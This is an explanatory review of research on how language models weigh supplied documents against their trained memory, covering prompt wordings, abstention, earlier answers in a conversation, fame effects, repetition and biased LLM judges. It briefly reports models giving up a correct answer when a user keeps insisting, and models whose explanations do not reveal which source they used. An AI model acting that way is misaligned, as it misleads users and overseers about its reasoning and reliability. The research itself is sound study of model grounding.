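A low QUIP-Score also doesn't always mean that a model hallucinated. A model that replied "I have no information from UnitedHealth" would score poorly because the passage doesn't contain those words, but it would have invented nothing. Addlesee and colleagues noticed that the Expert and Wikipedia prompts generally produced lower QUIP-Scores than Jodie, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to additional hallucinations. That may be right in many cases, but to check it, someone would have to read the answers and mark which claims the passage supports, as Lee and colleagues did with their atomic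 facts.

### Giving the model a graph instead of prose

Many organisations keep their facts in a database, where staff can change one entry without rewriting a page of text. Addlesee therefore also tried giving the models their information as a knowledge graph, which is a collection of items connected by labelled links. For example, a link labelled "closing time" might connect "the Linden" to "eight o'clock".

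Two structures worked well enough for Addlesee to recommend further research. One is a hierarchy, in which a hospital contains floors and a floor contains rooms. The other attaches a property directly to an item, as with the Linden and its closing time, so the model has only one link to follow. A system built this way could give current information in ordinary language. It might also be easier to inspect, because the owner could trace a wrong answer to a particular entry, or find that the entry was correct and the model had not used it.

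The evidence for particular structures is weak because the breakdown divides the questions into groups of about a dozen, so one answer moves a result by about 8 percentage points. The paper reports 13 questions about directions, but its percentages for that group fit 12. The results suggest which structures are worth trying, but they are too imprecise to rank the structures with any confidence.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

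All 50 questions in each domain had an answer in the passage. Addlesee tried unanswerable questions only informally, so there are no abstention rates for Jodie. This is a serious gap for a hospital robot or a café chatbot, because visitors don't know what the prompt contains. For example, the robot's developers deliberately didn't give it anyone's appointment schedule, to avoid confusing patients, but a patient could easily ask about that.

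In the closest published comparison, Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 331 questions after removing the answers from the supplied material. They included the plain instruction missing from Addlesee's study. They also tested the opinion-based prompt and a basic prompt that asked GPT-4o to cite a numbered fact from the material, or to write "no citation" if it found none. The table gives abstention rates when the model received all the remaining material, or only five entries chosen in one of two ways.

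| Prompt | All remaining material | Five entries closest to the question | Five entries closest to invented sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic citation | 26.6% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| Opinion-based | 32.0% | 38.4% | 39.3% |
| Plain instruction | 49.2% | 60.7% | 60.1% |

The opinion-based prompt was barely better than the basic one. It led to 18 more abstentions with all the material, six fewer with the entries closest to the question, and one more with the last set. The plain instruction beat the opinion-based prompt by at least 57 questions each time, and did better on each of the four policy topics however the researchers chose the material.

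The wording of the prompts helps to explain the difference. The plain instruction told the model not to use external knowledge or make unsupported assumptions, while the opinion-based prompt only banned adding opinions that the text didn't state. GPT-4o's poor result with the opinion-based prompt can't be due to the lack of a way to abstain, because that prompt told it to say that it didn't know if the text contained no relevant opinion.

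This tests Jodie only indirectly, because Foo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to respond as if it were the person who held the opinions, while Addlesee asked models to report what a quoted person had said. Still, it is the best available evidence on the choice the Linden's owner faces, and it favours the plain instruction when the prompt lacks the fact. The owner could also use both, by quoting a speaker and telling the model to answer only from the quotation. Zhou and colleagues got their best results from a combination of this kind.

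### One question at a time

Addlesee's models answered each question separately, with no conversation before it. In the hospital, a patient and a companion may talk to each other as well as to the robot, so Addlesee and colleagues first had Vicuna judge whether a remark was meant for the robot. It was right 53% of the time from the words alone and 85% of the time when it was also told whether the speaker was looking at the robot. People with dementia also tend to pause in the middle of a sentence, so the developers had the system ask for the missing part instead of answering an incomplete question. The Jodie test's accuracy figures apply only once the robot has a complete question that is clearly addressed to it.

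Conversation also adds text to the prompt that the developer didn't write. Each new answer may depend on what people said earlier, some of which may be false. Addlesee warns about this and reports that the model repeated a false driving time when the prompt contained one. Quoting Jodie protects against such errors no better than quoting Bob. If a hospital entered the wrong waiting time after a medication, better grounding could make the robot more dangerous, because it would be more likely to repeat the error.

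In the trials, the researchers relied on precautions outside the prompt. Hospital staff ran the sessions and could correct the robot if it said something untrue about the hospital, whereas no staff would be listening to the Linden's chatbot. The system was also reset between participants so that one visitor's claims couldn't affect the answers given to the next. Addlesee and colleagues accept that their efforts will never eliminate hallucinations, and they advise anyone who deploys such a system to delete the conversation history.

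### Similar wording on later models

Addlesee's models all date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a test of the Jodie prompt on newer ones. *Context-DPO* comes closest to a replication, comparing its training method with two of Zhou and colleagues' wordings. One is the attributed wording, "based on the given text". The other, which is closer to Jodie, combines the opinion-based question with an instruction to read the text.

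The researchers tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of altered passages. One set describes well-known people and places, with one fact changed in each description, and the other comes from Natural Questions. The figures are context-follow rates, in per cent.

| Model | Descriptions: plain | Descriptions: attributed | Descriptions: opinion and instruction | Natural Questions: plain | Natural Questions: attributed | Natural Questions: opinion and instruction |
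|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 60.7 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 44.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 74.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 38.3 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the researchers scored the descriptions more strictly. For descriptions, a reply that also mentions the original fact doesn't count as following the text. Within each half, the combined wording beats the attributed wording for every model, and it beats the plain question in seven of eight cases, often by 20 points or more. This is encouraging for the Jodie prompt because these passages, unlike Addlesee's fictitious hospital, contradict the models' pre-training knowledge. But the combined wording includes an instruction, so these results don't isolate the speaker's effect either.

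Llama 3 8B is the exception. On the descriptions, the attributed wording lowered its context-follow rate by 10 points and the combined wording lowered it by 3. The combined wording did make the model rely less on memory, since the share of replies with the original fact fell from 44.3% to 30.3%, but more replies contained neither that fact nor the one in the text.

An invented frame can also increase hallucination. *Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (Addlesee, Sieińska et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment from the robot project, in which a model had to identify what each person in a conversation wanted. A story-style prompt made the model hallucinate more. Quoting Jodie involves much less fiction than telling a story, but a developer would be wise to test it on the business's own model and questions.

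Addlesee's questions would no longer be a demanding test, because current models are much stronger. In the original study, GPT-4 answered 47 of the 50 hospital questions correctly with the Basic prompt, which left only three errors that a different prompt could fix. A useful rerun would need passages that contradict what the models learned in pre-training and questions that the passages don't answer, with "Answer only from this passage" as one of the prompts.

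## How five recent models treat a document that contradicts them

Experiments with passages that contradict what a model learned in training have produced very different results. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept the answer they had learned, while *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models mostly switched to the passage's answer. In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tried to explain the difference by putting the same questions to five recent models in several ways. Most of the models almost always followed a false sentence that came with the question. Most followed it less often if they had answered the question earlier in the conversation.

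### Why the earlier results differ

Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, a Google model older than ChatGPT, that they had trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. They took passages from question-answering datasets and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the US had fought Germany. T5 gave the original answer for up to 20% of the altered passages after training on Natural Questions, and for up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

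That extra training probably explains much of T5's tendency to repeat memorised answers. Some of the retrieved passages lacked the answer, which rewarded memorising it. In one set of results, Longpre and colleagues report a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions from the training data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers didn't appear in that data. So T5 was mostly repeating answers from its training questions, whereas the Linden's owner has to worry about what a model learned in pre-training. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 29.5% ratio to 2.6%.

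Xie and colleagues asked chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, questions without any passage, noted each model's answers, and had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting different ones. In one passage, the town of Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has a royal palace. When they gave ChatGPT two such passages and nothing to support its original answer, it kept that answer only 3.7% of the time, even though they had also invited it to use its own knowledge.

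The same researchers also tested passages made by swapping words, and the models tended to keep their own answers. In one altered passage, London was the capital of the USA and the Washington Monument was one of its landmarks, but ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." This comparison is good evidence that a passage's coherence matters, because the models and questions were the same. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original, as in Zhou and colleagues' passage about Lady Gaga, while a passage written from scratch can avoid them.

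Fluent passages that contradicted the model's memory had much less effect when the prompt also contained a passage supporting that memory. With both passages in the prompt, ChatGPT gave its original answer 42.7% of the time and the contradicting answer 56.7%. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT gave that answer 18.8% of the time.

### One question asked six ways

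Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a collection built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions form three groups of 150, based on the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type, such as another film director, and put it into one confident sentence. That sentence was the whole document, and the models had no system prompt.

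The table shows how the prompts treat one of the obscure subjects, *Supercock*, a film directed by Gus Trikonis. The last column gives the share of questions about obscure subjects that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered with the document's answer.

| Condition | What the model receives | Claude follows the document |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Who directed *Supercock*? | Not applicable |
| Document alone | The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter. Who directed *Supercock*? | 100% |
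| Reported answer | You said "Gus Trikonis". Now: [the same sentence and question] | 98.0% |
| Earlier answer | The question, with "Gus Trikonis" as the model's own reply, and then a new message: New source disagrees. [the same sentence and question] | 95.3% |
| Document only | "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question." [a ban on prior knowledge, then the same sentence and question] | At least 91% |
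| Own knowledge | "Answer the following question based on your own knowledge." [a warning that the document may contain errors, then the same sentence and question] | 11.8% |

The last two rows cover only 34 obscure questions, so 11.8% is four questions. The paper reports that in this example, Claude names Nutter when told to rely on the document and Trikonis when told to rely on its own knowledge, with the false sentence in the prompt both times.

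### When the model has already answered

The table shows the results for all 450 questions, in per cent. The first column of figures shows how often each model was right with no document, and the others show context-follow rates.

| Model | Correct without document | Document alone | Reported answer | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
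| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

Four of the five models followed the document at least 96% of the time when it appeared alone. When the conversation also included the model's own answer, the rate fell by about 14 percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 43 for DeepSeek, but barely changed for Gemini.

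DeepSeek gave the document's answer in 53.4% of its replies and its trained answer in only about 21%. The remaining 25.5% matched neither, because DeepSeek hedged, for example, or named someone else.

A reported answer differs from an earlier one in where it appears in the transcript. A chat model keeps no record of the conversation between turns, so the program running the chatbot resends the whole transcript for each new reply, with labels marking which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. "You said 'Gus Trikonis'" is in the user's part, so it is only the user's claim about the model and might be wrong. In the earlier-answer condition, the name is in the model's part. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the commercial models treat the reported answer as more information from the user, and treat only the answer in their own turn as a commitment.

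An answer's position in the transcript seems to matter more than who produced it. The models didn't write their earlier answers during these conversations; a program copied them from the run without a document and inserted them under the model's label. This is useful to developers because a program can also remove earlier answers from the transcript.

The two prompts differ in more than the conversation's structure, which the paper describes as the only change. Only the earlier-answer prompt includes the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models more cautious. This wording could account for part of the fall for Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Unlike these three models, Llama followed the document slightly more often with an earlier answer than with a reported one.

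For the Linden, the main lesson is to supply the facts early. If the closing time is in the system prompt, the model has it before the customer's first question, much as in the document-alone condition. A chatbot that searches only when a question seems to need it is more likely to answer from memory before it sees the right page. Suppose a customer asks when the café closes, the search finds nothing, and the chatbot answers "six" from memory. A later question brings up the page that says "eight", but the transcript already contains the chatbot's own answer of "six". The same can happen when someone asks ChatGPT a question and then pastes in a document.

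Telling the model to disregard its earlier answers may not be enough. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos over several turns. Instructing one small model to ignore its earlier answers did not improve its accuracy, which went from 58.0% to 54.7% across 300 conversations. Questions about videos differ greatly from questions about opening hours, but deleting a wrong answer from the transcript would be safer than telling the model to ignore it.

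Models can also abandon a correct answer they have already given. *KC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a database returned two phone numbers, one marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first rejected that number but accepted it when a simulated user kept insisting. This is much more pressure than a single sentence introduced as a new source puts on a model.

### Famous facts are harder to override

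How often the models followed the document depended heavily on how famous the subject was. The first three columns show how often they did so after an earlier answer, in per cent. The last column shows the rate for famous subjects when there was no earlier answer.

| Model | Obscure | Middling | Famous | Famous, document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 | 98.7 |
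| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 | 72.0 |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, a subject's fame made almost no difference until the model had given its own answer. After that, the rate was 23.6 points lower for famous subjects than for obscure ones.

Jeripity Venkata also measured the effect without dividing the questions into groups, using a logistic regression:

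ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(views + 1).

Here p is the probability that the model follows the document, "views" is the number of monthly page views, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results. For Claude, b was −0.39, so the odds of following the document fall by about 32% each time the views multiply by about 2.7. Suppose Claude follows the document 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) for a subject with 100 views. For a subject with 10,000 views, the formula gives odds of about 3 to 1, or 76%.

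The other models' coefficients ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Gemini's is the least reliable because it is no longer statistically significant when unclear replies are counted as a separate outcome.

A likely reason is that famous facts appear more often in training data, so the model learns them more firmly. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. When the prompt contained a passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorisation ratio reached 80% on the most popular questions. The pattern also fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models ground their answers better on obscure topics.

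Only Llama showed a clear fame effect when the document came alone. Its baseline answers suggest that real knowledge often caused this effect. In the reported-answer condition, it followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but only 56.6% of those it had got right. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, so it may be reasonable for a model to reject them. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier.

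The fame effect mostly helps a small café, which few web pages mention, but is less favourable to a hospital with its own rule about aspirin. Opening hours also change, though, and that may matter more than fame. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarises experiments in which supplied text was less persuasive on facts that change regularly than on facts that never do. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the text better than its popularity did. This is a problem for businesses, because the facts they most need to update are the ones that change.

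Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. This was a weak test, because the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the counts covered edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question.

### Telling the model which source to use

The instruction test used 100 of the questions and no earlier answer. With the instruction "Based ONLY on the following document", all five models had a context-follow rate of 100%. With "based on your own knowledge", the rate was 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

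These overall rates seem to leave out replies that matched neither answer. The paper's separate results for obscure, moderately well-known and famous subjects are lower, but every model still followed the document at least 91% of the time in each group when told to use nothing else.

Jeripity Venkata calls this framing the most powerful variable in the study because it moved the rates by 29 to 94 points. Nearly all of that movement comes from the instruction to use the model's own knowledge. Four models already followed the document at least 96% of the time without being told to, so "Based ONLY on" could raise their rates by at most 4 points. Llama started at 84.7%, so it had the most room to improve. The own-knowledge prompt also warns that the document may contain errors, which gives models a reason to distrust the document in addition to the instruction to use their own knowledge.

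DeepSeek's 70.8% may partly reflect a lack of knowledge rather than disobedience. The model could answer only 39.6% of the questions correctly by itself, so for many of them the false sentence may have been the only specific answer it had. But it also followed the document on 39.4% of the famous subjects, which it should have known more about.

In a follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata repeated the document-only test with 200 questions and eight models, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. The models gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time, and none gave the correct answer from memory. However, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that instructions still leave a gap.

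Neither of Jeripity Venkata's studies combined the document-only instruction with an earlier answer, which is probably the most important missing condition for a chatbot. The instruction might bring Claude's 85.1% back to nearly 100%, or the earlier answer might still interfere, as it did with the video model.

The follow-up also shows that a developer can't easily tell from a model's explanation which source the model used. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts, its two explanations were almost as similar as when its answers matched (0.784 against 0.817, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning). For example, one false document said that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Claude accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under another, but both times its explanation mentioned his astronomy, a comet he co-discovered and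 his guitar playing.

### From false sentences to real documents

One independent researcher wrote *Three Regimes*, spending about $110 on access to the models. Its discussion section reports that GPT-5.5 followed the document on 94.6% of famous facts after an earlier answer, but the paper's own table gives that figure for obscure facts and 71.0% for famous ones. The paper also lists an article under another author's name with the identification number of Xie and colleagues' paper, then presents the two as conflicting studies. These mistakes don't affect the measurements, but they are a reason to want an independent replication.

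The scoring is crude too. A program searched each reply for words of at least six letters from the expected answer, so it could miss a short surname such as "Nolan". Simple matching can also wrongly credit a reply that says David Nutter did not direct the film, because the reply contains his name. The follow-up has a rule for such denials, and its high document-only rates suggest that scoring errors don't explain the main result.

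A more serious limitation is that the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly at baseline, so the document often contradicted a wrong answer rather than correct knowledge from pre-training. Most of the questions were also about films, books and other creative works, and each document was a single sentence, much shorter than the material a hospital or bank would supply.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with full-length documents, using only questions that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are successors to models in the earlier study. The questions covered health, economics and psychology. Each document supported a wrong answer and was written like an encyclopaedia article, with references. One gave the wrong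 emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest.

The models still gave the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own more often than the others. Gaps in the models' pre-training knowledge therefore don't fully explain the high rates of following one-sentence documents. Plausibility also made a difference, as the models mostly kept their own answers on FaithEval, an existing set of passages that contradict common knowledge more openly. Across all the tests, only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's pre-training knowledge.

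Real documents contradict a model's memory less often than these experiments suggest. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in text retrieved for fact-checking, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. In ordinary use, the model's memory will match the Linden's prompt on many points or contain nothing relevant.

All these rates measure how often a model follows a false statement in the document, so a model can have a high rate and still hallucinate. A reply that named David Nutter and then invented a detail about the film would still count as following the document, because the program checks only for the name.

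## Whether "use only this text" stops a model using its memory

When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only a one-sentence document, they followed it 100% of the time. Two larger experiments reached different conclusions about how reliable such an instruction is. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze told models to rely only on a passage, and the models still did much worse when the passage contradicted their memory. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found almost no such effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since models are less likely to draw on memory when copying a fact than when reasoning about one. But the experiments also differ in how well the models knew the facts and in who did the scoring.

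### Finding out what a model believes

A passage can contradict a model's memory only if that memory contains an answer, so Sun and colleagues built a separate test for each model. They started with two existing collections of questions on which real sources disagree. One question is what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. According to one passage, a significant number work in fishing, while according to another, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

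The researchers asked the model yes/no questions, in several wordings, about whether each possible answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer every time and rejected the other, and they called the accepted answer the model's belief. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, but only 177 for OLMo2 7B, a small open model. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests. Requiring them to reject the other answer reduces this bias, though the researchers acknowledge that some remains.

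Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage:

- An agreeing passage supports the model's belief.
- A plausible contradiction is a real passage that supports the other answer.
- An implausible contradiction is a passage that GPT-4o rewrote to break common knowledge or logic.

The instructions to GPT-4o include an example in which the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, more than twenty years before the United States existed. The real sources give 1892 and 1894. The instructions call for text that could trick an average person, but some of the results would trick few people, such as a passage on treating toothache at home that recommends sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil.

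The plausible contradictions come from real sources, so they may be true and the model's belief may be wrong. This makes them reasonably similar to the Linden's problem, where the prompt correctly contradicts the model.

### Five tasks with the same passages

The researchers gave the models five tasks. The table uses Kodimunai as its example, with a model whose memory points to fishing and a passage that points to IT and other professions.

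| Task | Instruction | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the full sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT, medicine and other fields |
| Passage only | Answer strictly from the passage, with no outside knowledge | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | Fishing |
| Passage and memory | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Both answers |
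| Two passages | Answer from both passages, even if they disagree | Both answers |

Every task except extraction was multiple choice with four options, one of which was always the answer from the model's memory. In this case the other two options were farming and aerospace engineering.

On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. On the memory-only task, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. So memory affected answers that should have used only the passage, and the passage had a larger effect on answers that should have ignored it. The model ignored implausible passages, such as nonsense about motor oil, more often than plausible ones. This favours the owner, since "The Linden closes at eight" is a plausible statement.

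These are the passage-only results for the five open models, in per cent. The fourth column shows results for a version of the plausible passage with an added explanation.

| Model | Agreeing | Plausible | Plausible, explained | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2 7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2 13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
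| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |

All five models did worse with both kinds of contradiction, although OLMo2 7B dropped by less than two points with implausible passages. OLMo2 13B did no better than guessing even when the passage agreed with its memory, so it probably had trouble with the task itself.

GPT-5.2's 31 points don't measure the share of questions on which memory overrode the passage, because accuracy alone doesn't separate those cases from other errors. A model that misreads an agreeing passage can still pick the right option from memory, which inflates the score that the others are compared with. A model that gets a contradicting passage wrong may have chosen farming, which is in neither the passage nor its memory, instead of fishing, the answer it remembers. The implausible passages might also be confusing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers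 kept a question only if two other models could answer it correctly from the passage.

Extraction hardly suffered. All five open models had higher F1 scores, which give partial credit, on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with their memory. Mistral's score rose from 76.7 to 85.2. Sun and colleagues suggest that an absurd claim is easier to locate because it stands out from ordinary facts. Copying also doesn't require the model to determine whether a sentence is true, so "1752" is no harder to copy than "1892".

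The models were worst at reporting a disagreement. On the task that combines passage and memory, the prompt warned that the source wasn't always reliable. Even so, when the contradiction was plausible, none of the five open models picked exactly the two right options more than 2.1% of the time. A chatbot built on any of them would probably fail to notice a doubtful closing time and mention both possibilities.

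### Stronger wording, explanations and repetition

Sun and colleagues tested three strengths of instruction on two small models. The weak one began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on", and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over the tasks, Mistral 7B's score rose from 45.7 with the weak wording to 49.5 with the strong wording, while OLMo2 7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8.

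Those averages include tasks where the model should use its memory. On the passage-only task, switching from the neutral to the strong wording lowered Mistral's accuracy from 57.5% to 53.9% with plausible contradictions and from 57.9% to 54.2% with implausible ones.

Under the neutral wording, Mistral scored higher when the passage contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it (44.8%). In the main experiment it did worse with contradicting passages, falling from 65.3% to 28.5%. The paper describes the overall pattern as unchanged, which is wrong for Mistral. The Mistral results are therefore weak evidence either way, and the evidence for a conflict effect comes mainly from GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models.

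Adding an explanation had a clearer effect. GPT-4o rewrote each plausible contradiction to include reasons for its answer. In the Kodimunai passage, the added reason was that better education and nearby cities had drawn residents into professional work. On the passage-only task, the explanations helped four of the five open models, raising Qwen2.5 14B from 70.2% to 85.5%. On the memory-only task, they lowered the same model from 25.7% to 4.1%. Explanations make a passage more persuasive even when the model is supposed to answer from memory.

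The explained passages were also longer, so the researchers made another version that repeated the original passage until it was about the same length. Repetition worked at least as well as the explanations on the passage-only task, and it interfered less with the models' answers on the memory-only task. Repetition is also easier, since the Linden's owner would only have to paste the line about closing at eight twice instead of writing a justification for it.

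*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) offers a reason why a second copy might help. A language model's internal representation of each word can draw only on the text before it. If the opening hours come before the customer's question, the model encodes them without any information about the question. When the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of the hours follows the first copy of the question. Repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the effect was neutral to slightly positive.

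*PARTREP* (2026) found a less consistent benefit. Full repetition raised Qwen2.5 3B's average accuracy by 1.6 points, but it lowered two of three models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both papers study general accuracy, so they don't show that repetition makes a model rely on the prompt over its memory.

*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examines what happens inside models as an assertion is repeated in the prompt. It finds that repetition changes some answers but never changes others, and that the effect levels off until further copies add nothing. Mentioning a fact such as a closing time a second time may therefore help, but a tenth mention probably won't.

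Repeating passages has a risk too. Sun and colleagues found fewer errors overall when they did this, but the remaining errors tended towards whichever answer appeared most often. If the Linden's owner updates the hours in one place and leaves the old time in three others, the model may give the old time.

### Writing sentences from false data

The models in the Charles University experiment had a less demanding task. Kochelka and colleagues gave them facts as triples, each representing one link in a knowledge graph, such as "the Linden | closing time | eight o'clock". The models had to express these facts in one or two natural sentences, with no question to answer or options to choose from.

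The facts came from questions that native speakers wrote about Czech and Slovak topics, using local Wikipedia pages. The researchers made false versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. This produced 2,847 sets of one to nine triples. Nine open-weight models wrote up every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples.

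Where all three versions of a fact existed, the average score was 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. False data scored 0.049 lower than true data, which is equivalent to about one text in 80 dropping from a perfect 5 to a 1. Language made a much bigger difference. The small models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

The models sometimes used their memory instead of the triples they were given, and an average of 4.44 can hide these errors. One set of triples dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date, despite an instruction to preserve every date exactly as given. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because that was before his birth. Tiny Aya, a much smaller model, received a triple giving Austria's short name as "PIENAP" and produced a general description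 of Austria instead.

The researchers then added a paragraph telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it, hedge or refuse. The average score fell by 0.012. About 88% of the texts received the same score as before, and nearly half were identical word for word.

The original prompt already included an instruction to use only the information in the triples, so the test compared that instruction with a longer one. The result therefore doesn't prove that instructions don't work. The change of −0.012 also covers true, fictional and false data together. The best models had almost no room to improve, since gpt-oss-120b already averaged 4.96. Llama 4 Scout could have been expected to benefit more than most, but its score fell by 0.188. The researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian, such as leaving in the bars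 that separate the parts of a triple.

A more serious objection is that many of the false facts may not have contradicted anything the models had learned. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to label each set as true, false or fictional, the models were right 33% to 54% of the time, and guessing would give about 33%. The researchers chose obscure local facts partly because models may have seen the usual test data in training. That was sensible, but if a model never learned when a Slovak theatre opened, it has no memory that conflicts with the wrong year.

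They partly addressed this by grouping the texts by how the model itself had labelled the data. For the two largest models, texts scored 4.94 for faithfulness when the model had labelled the data true and 4.92 when it had labelled the data false, so these models wrote up data they had identified as false almost as faithfully. The three small models together showed a bigger difference, 3.88 against 3.44, but two of the three, taken separately, scored higher on data they had labelled false.

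### When the judge has a memory too

All of these scores depend on Kimi K3 as the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts, the penalty for false data was 0.177, more than three times as large as with Kimi K3. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the experiment would have looked like decent evidence that models are less likely to follow supplied facts that conflict with their pre-training knowledge.

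Kochelka and colleagues had reason to trust Kimi more. After they finished adjusting the judge's instructions, they scored 108 texts by hand and measured each judge's agreement with their scores using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kimi reached 0.711 and DeepSeek 0.350. The two judges also differed on what had gone wrong. When the largest models had labelled the data false, DeepSeek reported hallucinations in 10.7% of the texts and Kimi in 0.7%.

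Kimi's scoring was also biased. On the 648 texts that people scored, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 for false data. That 0.19 difference is nearly four times the 0.049 penalty Kimi was used to measure. Subtracting the difference from the penalty would be wrong, because the hand-scored sample deliberately included many bad texts. But the penalty could easily come from Kimi's scoring rather than from the models that wrote the sentences.

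The researchers found only weak evidence that DeepSeek's harshness came from its own knowledge of Czech history. Neither judge could reliably tell which texts were false, and neither scored the texts it judged false more harshly than a human scorer did.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memory can bias a judge. A judge usually receives a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark, and only has to decide whether the two answers match. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with someone who had never played football. An answer that matched the new reference should have counted as correct.

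On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that marked every answer incorrect would have scored 50%. With plausible swaps, accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. Another test took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference matched their memory.

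Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. GPT-5's score on the same questions fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also found smaller drops for facts that change quickly.

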